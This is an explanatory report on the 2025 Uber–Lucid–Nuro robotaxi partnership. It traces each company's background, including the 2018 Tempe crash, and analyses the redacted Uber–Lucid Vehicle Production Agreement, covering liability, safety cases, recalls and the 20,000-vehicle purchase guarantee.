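# The 2025 Uber–Lucid–Nuro Robotaxi Deal

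## Uber, Lucid and Nuro before the deal

In July 2025 three American companies agreed to build and run a fleet of driverless taxis together. Lucid, which makes electric cars, supplies the vehicle, an SUV named the Gravity, and Nuro supplies the system that drives it. Uber supplies the customers, through the app people already use to order rides from human drivers. Uber also provides much of the money. It agreed to invest $300 million in Lucid and, if Lucid meets certain conditions, to buy at least 20,000 of the cars, directly or through partners. The companies announced the program on July 17 and planned to launch first in a major US city in 2026 and later in dozens of markets around the world (Lucid, 2025). The cars would be available only on Uber's app.

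A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver. SAE International, an engineering body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. The companies are aiming for Level 4, at which a car drives without human help but only within set areas and conditions, such as one part of a city in ordinary weather. The driver assistance in most new cars ranks lower because the driver still has to watch the road. Developers usually reach Level 4 by testing with a safety operator, a trained person in the driver's seat who is ready to take over. Nuro's Level 4 system, called Nuro Driver, consists of software and the sensors and computers it runs on.

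### Uber: riders but no driving system

Uber's strength was its scale. According to the announcement, it averaged 34 million trips a day and operated in 70 countries. Almost all of those trips had a human driver. Uber had spent about five years trying to build self-driving technology but had none of its own.

That effort, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), ran into trouble early. In December 2016 Uber's chief executive at the time, Travis Kalanick, put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without the permits California required. The state's motor vehicle department ordered them off the road about a week later, according to *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026). Uber kept testing in Tempe, Arizona, where one of its cars flipped over in a collision in March 2017.

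Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, sued Uber in February 2017. Its central allegation was that the engineer Anthony Levandowski had taken thousands of confidential documents from Waymo before Uber hired him to lead its self-driving work (Quinn, 2018, *Uber to Pay Waymo $245 million to Settle Dispute*). Levandowski had joined Uber through its purchase of Otto, a self-driving truck start-up. The companies settled in February 2018, five days into the trial. Uber gave Waymo 0.34% of its equity, which Fortune's *Uber settles trade secrets lawsuit with Alphabet's Waymo unit* (2018) valued at about $245 million, and promised to keep Waymo's confidential information out of its hardware and software. In *Uber and Waymo Reach Settlement* (2018), Kalanick's successor, Khosrowshahi, expressed regret over the handling of the Otto purchase but denied that any trade secrets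 had reached Uber, a question the jury never decided because the case settled.

Five weeks later, on the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe. The car, a modified Volvo SUV with a safety operator at the wheel, was driving itself at 45 mph when a woman began to push her bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* that the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. At that speed, the car was still about 370 feet away. The software tracked her the whole time but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. When it determined that a collision was imminent, it did not brake hard, because Uber's design ruled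 out emergency braking in such cases and relied on the operator to step in. The operator was looking down at her phone until about one second before impact, and she began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

The investigators found that the probable cause was the operator's inattention. They also faulted Uber for poor assessment of safety risks, weak oversight of its operators and inadequate measures against "automation complacency", the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works correctly. They attributed these failings to an inadequate safety culture, and they criticized Arizona's oversight of testing. The findings are relevant to the 2025 program because Nuro's plan for proving the Gravity safe includes supervised testing on public roads.

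The lawsuit and the crash surely hurt Uber's program, but Uber kept ATG for more than two and a half years after the crash, and reporting at the time of the sale pointed to financial reasons. An Associated Press story in Transport Topics (2020) described a company scaling back after the pandemic had battered its revenue. Uber sold ATG to Aurora, a self-driving start-up. Silicon Republic's *Uber sells autonomous car division to Aurora Technologies* (2020) cited a valuation of $4 billion for ATG, down from $7.25 billion the year before.

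Uber handed ATG over to Aurora and also invested $400 million in the company, so the cash in this "sale" went from the seller to the buyer. In return, Uber received 26% of Aurora, which the deal valued at $10 billion (Chapman and Hull, 2020, *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora*). That stake was worth far more than $400 million, so Uber was in effect swapping its own self-driving program for a share in Aurora's. Khosrowshahi joined Aurora's board and spoke of bringing its technology to Uber's network "in the years ahead". But Aurora (2020) said in the same announcement that its first product would be for trucks, so Uber still needed someone to drive its passengers.

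### Nuro: a driving system with no passengers

Jiajun Zhu and Dave Ferguson, two engineers from the Google project that became Waymo, founded Nuro in 2016. For most of its history, the company worked on small electric delivery vehicles that, Automotive Dive notes, were not designed to carry people. The first model was about half as wide as a sedan and had room for 12 bags of groceries. The second had no steering wheel, pedals or side mirrors, and Nuro became the first company to win an exemption for an automated vehicle from the federal road safety regulator. Its vehicles delivered groceries for the supermarket chain Kroger and, under a ten-year agreement from 2022, restaurant meals for Uber Eats. Uber and Nuro had therefore been partners for almost three years when they announced the robotaxi program.

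Nuro had meant to develop the driving system, manufacture the vehicles and run the fleets itself, but it could not pay for all of that. It laid off about 300 people in November 2022 and about 340 more in May 2023. *Self-Driving Tech Startup to License System to Automakers* (Hope, 2024) lists these layoffs among the troubles behind Nuro's change of strategy. In September 2024 Nuro (2024) announced that it would license the Nuro Driver to carmakers and ride services, and that the system would be available for passenger cars for the first time.

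Nuro's chief operating officer, Andrew Chapin, gave the reasons in an interview with WardsAuto a few months later. Chapin said that capital had become scarcer and more expensive, and that other companies were now willing to take on parts of the business that Nuro had once thought it had to own. Nuro had already dropped a 2022 arrangement to mass-produce its third delivery vehicle with the Chinese carmaker BYD. Chapin also argued that a ride service cannot make money if the self-driving system in each car costs $100,000 to $150,000 or more, and said Nuro's would cost "an order of magnitude less". Taken literally, that means about $10,000 to $15,000, though Chapin named no price.

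Nuro said its research vehicles had driven more than a million miles autonomously without causing an accident. The figure is encouraging, but a million miles is too few to show much about rare and severe crashes, and Nuro's driverless experience came from vehicles with nobody inside. In November 2024 the company was still extending its driverless tests to night-time and to speeds of up to 35 mph. It had also begun testing on highways. Nuro had not carried the public around a large city, which is harder than delivering groceries in the suburbs.

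Nuro could not name a robotaxi customer, but Chapin spoke of "significant interest" and expected the first commercial uses by late 2026. Investors still backed the company, which raised $106 million in April 2025 at a valuation of $6 billion. But because Nuro relied on licensing its technology, it needed a carmaker to install it in large numbers and someone to own the cars and find riders for them.

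### Lucid: a good car and a half-empty factory

Lucid began in 2007 as a battery company named Atieva and started building its first car, the Air sedan, in Arizona in 2021. *Motor Trend* named the Air its 2022 Car of the Year. The Gravity followed in December 2024, with a starting price of about $80,000 and an official range of up to 450 miles on a charge.

Range matters more in a taxi than in a family car because a taxi earns nothing while it charges. The announcement also emphasized the Gravity's redundant electrical and control systems, meaning that a second system can take over if the first fails. Without a driver to serve as part of the backup, the car must be able to steer and stop itself after a fault.

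Lucid's problem was that it sold too few cars. Lucid (2025) reported 10,241 deliveries for 2024, 71% more than the year before, with revenue of $807.8 million and a net loss of $2.71 billion, or about $265,000 per car delivered. Much of the loss came from the $1.18 billion it spent on research and development, including work on future models, but Lucid was losing money on its cars even without that. Its cost of revenue, roughly what it spent making the things it sold, was $1.73 billion, more than twice its revenue.

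Lucid built 9,029 cars in 2024, though the first phase of its Arizona plant could produce 34,000 a year and the company had been expanding it toward 90,000. Owning a plant costs about the same however many cars it builds, so each additional car lowers that cost per car.

Lucid aimed to build about 20,000 cars in 2025. Two weeks before the robotaxi announcement, Lucid (2025) reported that it had built 6,075 cars and delivered 6,418 in the first half of the year, which left nearly 14,000 to build in the second half. Even spread over six years, an order for 20,000 Gravitys was very large for a company that had built fewer than 25,000 cars in 2022, 2023 and 2024 combined.

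Lucid was in no danger of running out of money in the summer of 2025. At the end of March it had about $5.76 billion in liquidity (cash, investments it could sell and credit it could draw on), or roughly two years of losses at the 2024 rate (Lucid, 2025). Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, had been the majority shareholder since 2019 and held about 64% in March 2025. In August 2024 an affiliate of the fund had agreed to provide another $1.5 billion. Lucid could get money from its owner more easily than evidence that other people wanted its cars in large numbers. Peter Rawlinson, who had run the company since 2019, stepped aside in February 2025, and Marc Winterhoff was interim chief executive when Lucid signed with Uber.

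### Why the companies split the work

The split let each company skip the part of the business it was worst placed to pay for. Nuro could get its system into thousands of cars without building or owning any, which Chapin had called "a headwind to scalability" when Nuro tried to do it alone. Lucid could enter the robotaxi market without developing a Level 4 system; as Nuro describes the arrangement, Lucid fits the necessary hardware on its production line in Arizona, and Uber licenses the Nuro Driver. Nusca (2025), in *Uber, Lucid, Nuro partner to launch 20,000 U.S. robotaxis*, added a reason of timing. The federal government had turned hostile to electric vehicles, and both smaller companies needed funds. (The headline is too narrow, since the program is meant to reach other countries as well.)

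In exchange, Uber took on the new task of securing vehicles. In its ordinary business, drivers bring their own cars, so Uber can grow without buying any. For robotaxis, Uber has to either own the vehicles or choose fleet operators to buy them and run them on its app. Either option ties up a lot of capital, because each robotaxi is an $80,000 SUV plus a self-driving system.

The main reason to accept this is probably competition from companies that need Uber less. Tesla makes its own cars, writes its own driving software and takes bookings through its own app. Waymo buys its vehicles from carmakers but develops its own driving system and can reach riders through its own app. Both can change the car's software or the price of a ride without negotiating with a partner, and they keep the whole fare, but they also have to finance much more of the business themselves.

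Waymo is both a partner and a competitor of Uber. Its cars are available on Uber's app in Austin and Atlanta, which gives Uber driverless rides to sell at little expense. But Waymo has its own app and can withdraw its cars from Uber's. Maxwell reports that Waymo has since confirmed plans to end the arrangement and launch its own app in both cities in January 2028. Uber doesn't face that risk with the Lucid cars, because it or its fleet operators will own them.

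## Who builds, who drives and who answers for faults

Uber depends on Lucid to build its own cars and on Nuro to make them drive. Uber and Lucid set out most of this division of labor in the Vehicle Production Agreement, which they signed on July 16, 2025. Lucid attached the agreement to its *Form 8-K* (2025), a public report to the US securities regulator, after blacking out passages it considered private and not material to investors. The general duties are mostly legible, but the prices, technical specifications and data-sharing terms are missing entirely, and only fragments of the liability terms are readable.

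Nuro did not sign the contract between Uber and Lucid, which refers to it as the "ADS Provider" (ADS stands for autonomous driving software). Nuro has a separate Integration Agreement with Lucid. The contract also mentions a "governing bilateral agreement" between companies whose names Lucid blacked out. These are almost certainly Uber and Nuro, since Uber licenses the Nuro Driver. At least three two-company contracts therefore govern the car, and Lucid's filing contains only the Uber–Lucid one.

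### What each company does

The contract has two names for what looks like one vehicle. The Gravity Plus is the modified Gravity that Lucid builds, and the "Integrated Vehicle" is the same car once it runs Nuro's software. Most of Lucid's duties concern the Gravity Plus. The car gets the software only after it leaves the assembly line, when Uber commissions it.

Lucid has the longest list of duties. It must design, develop, test, build and deliver the Gravity Plus, and provide the engineers, factory, parts and tooling. It may build the cars in Casa Grande, Arizona, in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, or at any other site it chooses. Each car must meet Nuro's and Uber's specifications, the law, the safety standards in force at its destination, and Lucid's quality standards and warranty. The quality standards need only be "substantially similar" to those for the ordinary Gravity, so on paper Uber gets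 a car built about as carefully as a private buyer's. Lucid must inspect and test every car before it leaves the factory. This inspection can't test how well the car drives itself, because the driving software hasn't been installed yet.

Lucid must also certify that each car meets the applicable safety standards, since carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles. In its entry *LUCID USA, INC*, the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, already listed the company in 2024 as a manufacturer of completed vehicles, with the Gravity among its models.

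Nuro is responsible for the software. It alone must determine which requirements apply to autonomous operation and demonstrate that the Integrated Vehicle meets them. It also sends software updates over the air to cars already in service. Lucid must give Nuro access to the car's systems for these updates, but it does not test or install them and accepts no liability for defects in them. Lucid completely redacted the schedule that describes how updates are validated. This is a serious gap, because a robotaxi that has performed well may be running different software a month later.

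Lucid is responsible for the sensors and computers of the Nuro Driver. The contract classes the lidars (which measure distance with laser light), radars, cameras and processors as parts, along with their embedded firmware, and Lucid has to buy the parts. It is also responsible for its suppliers' failures as if they were its own. Responsibility therefore appears to fall to Lucid if a lidar fails and to Nuro if the car misjudges a left turn. The contract expressly excludes Nuro from the definition of a Lucid subcontractor, so Lucid does not answer for Nuro in the way it answers for a seat supplier. There may be further exceptions. The public copy omits a list of matters for which Lucid has "no responsibility or liability of any kind". A clause headed "Level 4 Autonomy" opens with something that Lucid need not and will not do, but the public copy omits what that is.

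Uber or its fleet operators own and run the cars. The unredacted terms contain little about how they must do so, since the contract is mainly about developing and buying vehicles. Uber must make sure the fleet is insured, and it must keep test vehicles away from every outside company except Nuro. Any rules on cleaning, charging or daily checks may be in the fleet purchase terms, which Lucid blacked out in full, or in Uber's contracts with the fleet operators. Uber designed the in-cabin experience that the companies showed in January 2026, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *CES 2026*. The cars keep their Lucid badges, but Lucid has agreed not to market to Uber's users in connection with the contract without Uber's consent.

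### What Nuro owes Lucid

Lucid had to have the Integration Agreement in place by the day it signed with Uber. It did not attach that agreement to its filing, but the Vehicle Production Agreement sets a minimum for what it must contain. Nuro has to:

- deliver the specifications for turning a Gravity into a Gravity Plus;
- maintain insurance, in an amount that the public copy omits;
- indemnify Lucid, meaning cover its losses, for claims arising from certain acts or omissions, which Lucid partly blacked out;
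- give Lucid the information it needs to comply with regulations;
- keep procedures in place for promptly fixing any failure to meet the requirements that the software causes;
- introduce Lucid to suppliers of the self-driving hardware and help it deal with them.

Nuro must have procedures for fixing faults promptly, but the legible wording sets no deadline and no penalty for delay. The Integration Agreement may be stricter. The indemnity is only as good as Nuro's ability to pay, which is presumably why insurance is also required.

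Nuro made these promises to Lucid. If Nuro is slow to correct its software, Uber has to rely on its own agreement with Nuro or press Lucid to enforce the Integration Agreement. Nuro probably cannot enforce anything in the Vehicle Production Agreement, because Uber and Lucid agreed that outsiders would benefit from it only where it specifically provides for that.

### Permits for two kinds of driving

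Under Article 6, Lucid must obtain the permits to make, sell and deliver the Gravity, and for a person to drive it on public roads. "Uber and/or the ADS Provider" must obtain the permits for autonomous operation, and Lucid must give them any information about the car that they need to apply.

The "and/or" leaves Uber and Nuro to divide their share between themselves. *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Nuro received the California permit to test the Gravity without a safety operator.

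Uber and Lucid appear to have reconsidered the split in a second agreement, signed in April 2026, for a robotaxi based on Lucid's midsize model. The version that Lucid (2026) filed has a longer article on permits, with the names of the responsible companies blacked out. Lucid must now supply the documents needed to operate the self-driving car in each market as well as those needed to sell it. The summary in Lucid's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) adds that Uber's commitment to buy cars outside the United States depends on Lucid's ability to obtain and keep the applicable permits. Lucid has probably taken on more of the regulatory work abroad, but the redactions make it unclear how much.

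### What the safety case must contain

Besides a regulator's permit to put the car on the road, the companies need their own grounds for believing it is safe. For this, the contract relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough for a stated use. Nuro develops the safety case, and Lucid must make "commercially reasonable efforts" to supply the information Nuro needs, which is a fairly modest standard.

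The safety case centers on evidence that the car avoids unreasonable risk throughout its life. The contract gives two standards as examples, ISO 26262 and "ISO 24418". ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctioning electronics. "ISO 24418" looks like a misprint for ISO 21448, which deals with hazards that arise without a malfunction. A driverless car needs both kinds of analysis, because its software can misinterpret a scene even when nothing has broken, as Uber's did before the fatal Tempe crash.

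Nuro also has to describe the car and the software, where and how the companies intend to use them, and how they interact with people. This description limits what the rest of the argument can prove, because evidence gathered on quiet suburban streets would not support a claim about highways. The claims and evidence should follow industry standards, and Nuro must show that its test tools and databases are credible. Showing that the tools are credible is demanding for a company that relies heavily on simulation, since a million simulated stops may prove very little if the simulated brakes respond faster than the real ones.

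The other two subjects are how the companies will keep the car safe over its useful life and whether it meets the safety and performance requirements that Nuro, Lucid and Uber have agreed on. Those requirements give Uber and Lucid some influence over a document that Nuro writes.

These provisions are less binding than they sound. The safety case is only "anticipated to address" these subjects. The unredacted text doesn't require a completed safety case before the vehicles carry passengers, and it doesn't give Uber, Lucid or an outside reviewer the right to reject it. The redacted passages or Uber's agreement with Nuro may contain such terms.

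### Changing the design

Uber and Lucid expected Nuro's specifications to change as testing went on. Any revision must go through the contract's change procedure and is not binding until a condition that Lucid redacted is met. The procedure for changes other than Lucid's own, presumably Uber's, is also mostly illegible. It differs before and after series production begins, probably because changing a running production line costs more.

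The rules for changes that Lucid proposes are clearer. Lucid needs Uber's written agreement to alter the specifications or the car unless the law requires the change, the change addresses a possible performance problem or hazard, or the car still conforms to Nuro's specifications afterward. In these three cases, Lucid must tell Uber when the change will happen and how it will affect the car. Lucid may also replace obsolete parts or make the car easier to build at its own discretion, as long as the car still meets all the requirements.

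The exception for changes that meet the specifications deserves the most attention. Suppose Lucid switches to a new brake controller that meets them all. If Nuro tuned its software to some undocumented behavior of the old controller, the car may now stop differently. The contract requires Lucid to work with Nuro so that changes don't cause failures, but the legible text doesn't give Nuro a veto.

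Lucid monitors new regulations that affect the car when a person drives it. Nuro has a role in tracking new rules on self-driving, but the public copy omits most of the wording on this. If a new rule applies identically to the ordinary Gravity, Lucid pays to make the Gravity Plus comply. The public copy also omits most of the terms on who pays for other changes.

### The steering committee

A joint steering committee oversees the work. Uber and Lucid each appoint two members, who must know the subject and have the authority to make decisions for their company. Nuro has no seat. The committee meets at least once a month, normally by video, and either company can call a special meeting. Its duties include tracking progress and the cost of developing the car.

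Each company has one vote on the committee, so every decision needs both. If the committee can't agree, the question goes to one senior executive from each company, and then to arbitration if the executives can't agree either. A decision has no legal force until the companies confirm it in writing, which they can do by email. The committee can't amend the contract or rule on whether a company has broken it, but disputes about breaches go to the committee first so that it can try to settle them.

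It is hard to judge how much power this gives the committee, because Lucid blacked out the list of matters that need the committee's approval. The companies seem content with the arrangement, since their 2026 agreement for the midsize robotaxi keeps the same committee and lets its members stay on.

The last step is arbitration in San Francisco, where a single arbitrator hears the case under the streamlined rules of JAMS, a private arbitration firm, and may award only money. If Uber and Lucid deadlock over a sensor mount, for example, the arbitrator can apparently make one of them compensate the other but can't order Lucid to build the mount differently. The companies must keep the proceedings and their existence confidential unless the law requires disclosure, and must continue their work in the meantime wherever the dispute allows it.

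### A fault that appears only when car and software meet

These rules are easiest to test on a fault that can't be clearly assigned to one company. Suppose a robotaxi is following a van at 30 mph and the van slows. Nuro's software commands gentle braking, but the brakes respond a fifth of a second later than the software allows for, during which the car travels almost nine feet. The software detects no slowing and commands harder braking. The car then stops so sharply that the driver behind runs into it. When a person drives the same car, the brakes feel normal, and in Nuro's simulator the software brakes smoothly.

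The contract uses the term "Interoperability Issue" for a failure in the interaction between the software and the car that leaves the Integrated Vehicle materially short of the contract's requirements. The failure must not be "solely attributable" to the software, and it must be impossible to reproduce after removing the software from an otherwise conforming car.

Whether the clause applies to the late braking depends first on Nuro's specifications, which Lucid blacked out. If, for example, they require the brakes to respond within 0.1 seconds and the brakes always take 0.3, Lucid has built a car that doesn't conform, and a bench test would show it. If the specifications allow 0.3 seconds but Nuro wrote its software for 0.1, only the software is at fault, and Nuro has to correct it under the Integration Agreement.

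Suppose the delay occurs only when the battery is full. Electric cars slow down partly by using their motors as generators, and a full battery has little room for the energy, so the friction brakes must do more. In this scenario, Lucid knew about the small delay but did not think it mattered, because drivers adjust without noticing. Nuro's specifications gave one response time and did not mention the battery. Both companies contributed to this interoperability issue, and the sharp stop disappears when a person drives.

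The removal test doesn't reliably show who is at fault. Some of Lucid's code exists only to pass requests from Nuro's software to the brakes. If that code doubled every request, Lucid would be entirely at fault, but the failure would disappear if Nuro's software were removed, because pressing the brake pedal might never use that code. The clause excludes failures that are solely the software's fault, but not failures in Lucid's part of the connection. A failure can therefore meet the definition even if the companies don't share the blame equally, or at all.

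The next step is a root-cause analysis. Lucid must "reasonably support" it and share findings that might help, so another party probably leads it, but the public copy does not identify that party. The investigators would want recordings of what the software requested and how the car responded. Lucid redacted the data-sharing clause and its exhibit, so the terms on who holds such data and who may see it are not public.

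Uber and Lucid then divide responsibility for the correction "in proportion to the Parties' relative fault". The "Parties" to this contract are Uber and Lucid, so it is unclear who covers Nuro's share. Suppose the analysis puts 40% of the blame on Lucid and 60% on Nuro, and the correction costs $1 million. Uber neither wrote the software nor built the car, so on a literal reading Lucid pays the whole $1 million and would have to recover $600,000 from Nuro through the Integration Agreement. On the other reading, Lucid pays $400,000, and Uber pays $600,000 for the software it licensed and recovers that money from Nuro itself. Neither reading is certain, but the second fits better with the rest of the contract, in which Lucid repeatedly declines responsibility for self-driving. The sentence continues into a redacted passage that may settle the point.

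If Uber and Lucid disagree about the percentages, the dispute goes to the steering committee, then to the executives and finally to arbitration. Nuro, which knows most about the software, is not a party to that arbitration. Neither Uber nor Lucid can demand documents from the other unless the arbitrator finds a substantial need. Lucid could have to argue over the same fault twice, with Uber under one contract and with Nuro under another, and the two proceedings might produce different percentages.

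### Recalls and injuries

Late braking could also be a safety defect, in which case the rules on recalls would apply. Uber and Lucid must promptly tell each other about any possible defect. If a government agency asks Uber about the car, Uber passes the inquiry to Lucid to answer. Between the two companies, only Lucid can decide on a recall, though a regulator can still order one.

Lucid must carry out recall repairs at its own expense. This seems to conflict with the rule that divides responsibility for correcting an interoperability issue according to fault, and the legible text does not explain how the two fit together. Perhaps Lucid pays first and recovers part of the cost later. If the remedy is new driving software, Lucid would have to declare the recall and then wait for Nuro to send the update.

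The driver who hit the back of the robotaxi may meanwhile sue for injuries. The contract determines only which company ends up paying, not what that driver is owed. Lucid agrees to defend Uber against product liability claims and cover its losses, with exceptions. Lucid blacked out most of the exceptions, but one concerns violations of the law, including the rules on permits for autonomous vehicles. Uber makes Lucid a similar promise, but the causes of the claims it covers are entirely blacked out. A suit over the late brake would probably be a "Joint Claim", the contract's term for a claim that the allegations or evidence don't place under only one company's promise. The public copy omits which company would lead the defense, most of the rule for sharing the costs, and the limits on what Uber and Lucid can owe each other.

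To back these promises, Lucid carries product liability insurance that must expressly cover ride-hailing, and Uber or its fleet operators carry commercial auto insurance. The coverage amounts are redacted. These terms matter more now that there may be nobody in the car to override a bad stop. Kothari reported in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch* that the companies began testing Gravitys without a safety operator in the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2026.

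### Warranty, inventions and memory

Ordinary breakdowns fall under the warranty, but the public text is of little help in working out its terms for robotaxis. Lucid attached its standard 2026 warranty, which covers the basic vehicle for four years or 50,000 miles and the battery for eight years or 100,000 miles. On its own, that warranty would not cover a robotaxi, because it excludes taxis and ride-sharing, and Lucid may void it if an owner uses the car that way. An addendum changes the terms for the Gravity Plus, but Lucid blacked out two pages of it. The mileage limits matter most, because a robotaxi that drives 150 miles a day would pass 50,000 miles in eleven months. A separate Aftermarket Services Agreement, which Lucid did not attach, governs repairs.

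Uber and Lucid each keep their own intellectual property. Lucid grants Uber a license to certain technology, if any exists, for integrating the car and the software. The public copy omits the terms of that license. Each company may use the other's suggestions in its own products.

They also agreed to protect each other's confidential information. However, if employees unintentionally remember some of it and no longer know where it came from, their company may use it to improve its products. This exception does not cover documents, which were the subject of Waymo's lawsuit against Uber, and it transfers no patents or copyrights.

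## What Uber is bound to buy

Under the contract that Lucid filed on July 17, 2025, Uber and its fleet operators "will purchase" at least 20,000 of the cars. This promise binds Uber only if Lucid meets certain conditions, and outsiders can read just part of them. In a press release the same day, Lucid and its partners announced that Uber "aims to deploy" 20,000 or more of the cars over six years, but that aim is not binding.

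### A target, a commitment and an order

Uber's contract with Lucid requires Uber and its fleet operators to buy 20,000 vehicles if Lucid meets the contract's conditions. The contract calls this number the "Minimum Quantity Guarantee". The press release alone does not commit Uber to putting any number of cars on the road. Its closing legal notice lists the number of vehicles among the forward-looking statements, which investors must not treat as a guarantee.

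Uber's guarantee is a conditional commitment, which is weaker than a firm order. The contract has a separate term, "Order", for a purchase order that Uber or a fleet operator sends to Lucid, naming the place of delivery among other things. The legible text contains no Order for any production cars. EVs and Beyond's *Uber becomes major Lucid shareholder with 20,000 vehicle order* therefore overstated the deal when it reported "an order for 20,000 Gravity SUVs". Lucid could build, deliver and bill for cars under a firm order, but under the guarantee it has to meet the conditions and wait for orders. If too few come, it has a claim against Uber only after the purchase period ends.

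The guarantee also covers less than the press release in one respect. As far as the legible text shows, it obliges Uber to buy cars but not to run them. Uber could meet it by buying 20,000 Gravitys and leaving them unused, though it would have no reason to.

### Two blocks of 10,000

Under Section 7.1 of the contract, Uber and its fleet operators must buy the first 10,000 of the 20,000 vehicles within a period whose length Lucid redacted, and the other 10,000 within six years. Both periods begin at the start of production. Uber and Lucid were aiming to start production in late 2026, so on that schedule the six years would end in late 2032.

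The hidden period is presumably shorter than six years, and its length matters a good deal to Lucid. If it is two years, Uber must buy an average of 5,000 cars a year during it, more than half of Lucid's 2024 production. If it is four years, the average falls to 2,500. The visible text doesn't require Uber to spread its purchases evenly over the hidden period or the six years, so Uber might be able to leave much of the buying until late in each.

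Purchases by fleet operators count toward the total. The operators didn't sign the contract, so Uber is presumably responsible for any shortfall if they decline to buy. Another clause supports this reading by referring to the purchases in Section 7.1 as Uber's obligations.

Uber may reduce the second block by the number of certain other vehicles it buys, up to 10,000. Lucid redacted which vehicles count, but the April 2026 contract shows that they are the midsize robotaxis. So even if Lucid did everything right, Uber never had an unconditional duty to buy 20,000 Gravitys, because it could replace up to 10,000 of them with another Lucid model.

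Apart from this substitution, Uber may reduce the guarantee "only under the following conditions". There are two of them, and Lucid blacked out both.

### What Lucid has to do first

Lucid's own summary of the contract, in the same filing, gives the main conditions in general terms:

- Lucid must be able to build the volume that Uber and the fleet operators need, in line with their forecasts.
- The cars must meet certain quality thresholds.
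- Lucid must fill orders on time.
- Lucid must keep making the ordinary Gravity.

The summary gives no figures for the defect threshold or the grace period on deliveries, so outsiders can't judge how easily Lucid can meet these conditions. A limit of one serious defect per hundred cars, for example, would be much easier to meet than one per thousand, as would a grace period of three months rather than a week.

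The two blacked-out grounds for reducing the guarantee are probably quality thresholds and timely delivery, since neither appears in the readable text as a ground for buying fewer cars. The contract's readable text does cover volume, in the opening words of Section 7.1, and continued production, in a separate clause. The 2026 contract fits this guess, because it has three blacked-out grounds and Lucid's summary of it adds one new condition, on permits outside the United States.

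Section 7.1 also makes the guarantee "subject to Lucid's compliance with the terms and conditions of this Agreement". Read literally, this would let Uber stop buying because Lucid was late with a document. Uber could argue for that reading, but an arbitrator would probably reject it, since the same section limits the grounds for a reduction and another article allows a company to end the contract only over a material breach.

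None of the legible conditions concerns Nuro. If Lucid builds good cars on time, Uber apparently has to buy them even if the Nuro Driver isn't ready, a state refuses a permit for driverless operation, or too few people want the rides. This looks like the largest risk Uber accepted. A carmaker is unlikely to have agreed to other terms, because it has no control over any of those things.

Section 2.7 may give Uber some protection, but it is so heavily redacted that even its heading is missing. It seems to cover replacing Nuro. It bars companies under some kind of ownership from a role in the program and requires Lucid to have something in place, perhaps a new integration agreement, before the change takes effect. Uber and Lucid would also have to negotiate how Uber meets its purchase obligations, probably on a new timetable. The obligations would "survive", so even on this reading, a failure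 by Nuro would delay Uber's purchases, not cancel them. A longer version of the section in the 2026 contract covers what happens if those negotiations fail, but Lucid redacted the outcome.

### Forecasts and orders

Exhibit A, the fully redacted "Fleet Purchase Terms", governs ordering, delivery and service after delivery. Its terms would determine how the six-year purchase commitment translates into monthly production.

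The list of definitions includes a "Binding Forecast", whose meaning is given in Exhibit A. In supply contracts, a buyer commonly gives the manufacturer a rolling forecast for the next year or more, and the forecast for the nearest months is binding so that the manufacturer can safely order parts. If Exhibit A works this way, Uber commits in steps. It might be free to change its plans for cars a year away but not for cars due next quarter. The number of binding months, the permitted changes and Lucid's right to refuse an order are unknown.

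The forecasts also affect the guarantee, because Section 7.1 measures Lucid's ability to supply cars against them. If Uber forecast 200 cars for a month and then asked for 600, Lucid's failure to deliver the extra 400 probably wouldn't count against it.

An individual purchase order can't change the 20,000-vehicle commitment. The main agreement overrides its exhibits, and both override purchase orders. Uber and Lucid also rejected in advance any new terms printed on an order form or invoice unless both companies sign them.

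### How the contract can end

Either company may end the contract for cause. The grounds are a material breach that the other company fails to correct within a set time after receiving notice, and bankruptcy or similar events, such as the appointment of a receiver or the closing of the business. Lucid blacked out the notice periods and the contract's expiration date.

The termination article gives neither company the right to leave merely because the plan no longer makes sense. The article has no fully redacted section that could contain such a right, though the right could appear elsewhere in the contract. Under the unredacted terms, Uber can't cancel because Waymo has cut its fares or another carmaker has offered something cheaper.

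The bankruptcy ground could matter in practice. EVs and Beyond reported that Winterhoff, Lucid's interim chief executive, had confirmed that the company's cash and credit would not last until it broke even. The contract also defines an "Insolvency Event" broadly enough to include a default on any loan, but the unredacted text never uses the term. It may be left over from an earlier draft, or it may appear in a redacted passage.

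If either company ends the contract, the guarantee ends too, because Article 7, which contains it, isn't on the contract's list of articles that continue after termination. Uber would then have no duty to buy more cars, though Lucid could presumably still claim for an earlier breach.

If Lucid met every condition and Uber bought only 12,000 cars, Lucid's claim could be worth close to the full profit on the other 8,000, or far less. The arbitrator can award only money, so Lucid couldn't make Uber buy the remaining cars. The unredacted text sets no fixed payment for each missing car, so Lucid would have to prove its loss. The contract also excludes some kinds of loss and appears to cap the total, but Lucid blacked out both limits. Such exclusions often cover lost profits, which could be most of Lucid's loss.

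### Exclusivity in both directions

The robotaxis are only for Uber's app, and the contract's definition of a fleet operator reflects this. The readable text has no rule for an operator that lists a car on a rival app or sells it after two years. Such rules would naturally belong in Exhibit A or in Uber's contracts with the operators.

Section 7.3 limits Lucid as well. Its heading is blacked out, but the title of the article it belongs to includes the word "exclusivity". The section says "Lucid shall not" do something for a period after the start of production, and no later than a certain date. A similar promise was to apply to a second vehicle if the companies reached a further agreement, and some time limits could be extended.

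The restriction most likely bars Lucid from supplying robotaxis to Uber's competitors. It might only stop Lucid from selling the same modified Gravity to a named rival, or it might keep Lucid out of every other robotaxi program for years. Investors can't tell which, and the difference matters to Lucid because it hopes to use this deal to enter a market it has described as worth trillions of dollars.

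The deal sets a minimum number of sales for Lucid, but no legible clause stops Uber from buying robotaxis elsewhere. Uber has already made an agreement with another carmaker, Rivian (*Master Framework Agreement*, 2026).

### If Lucid delivers late

Lucid could be late in starting production or late in filling orders, and the two have different effects.

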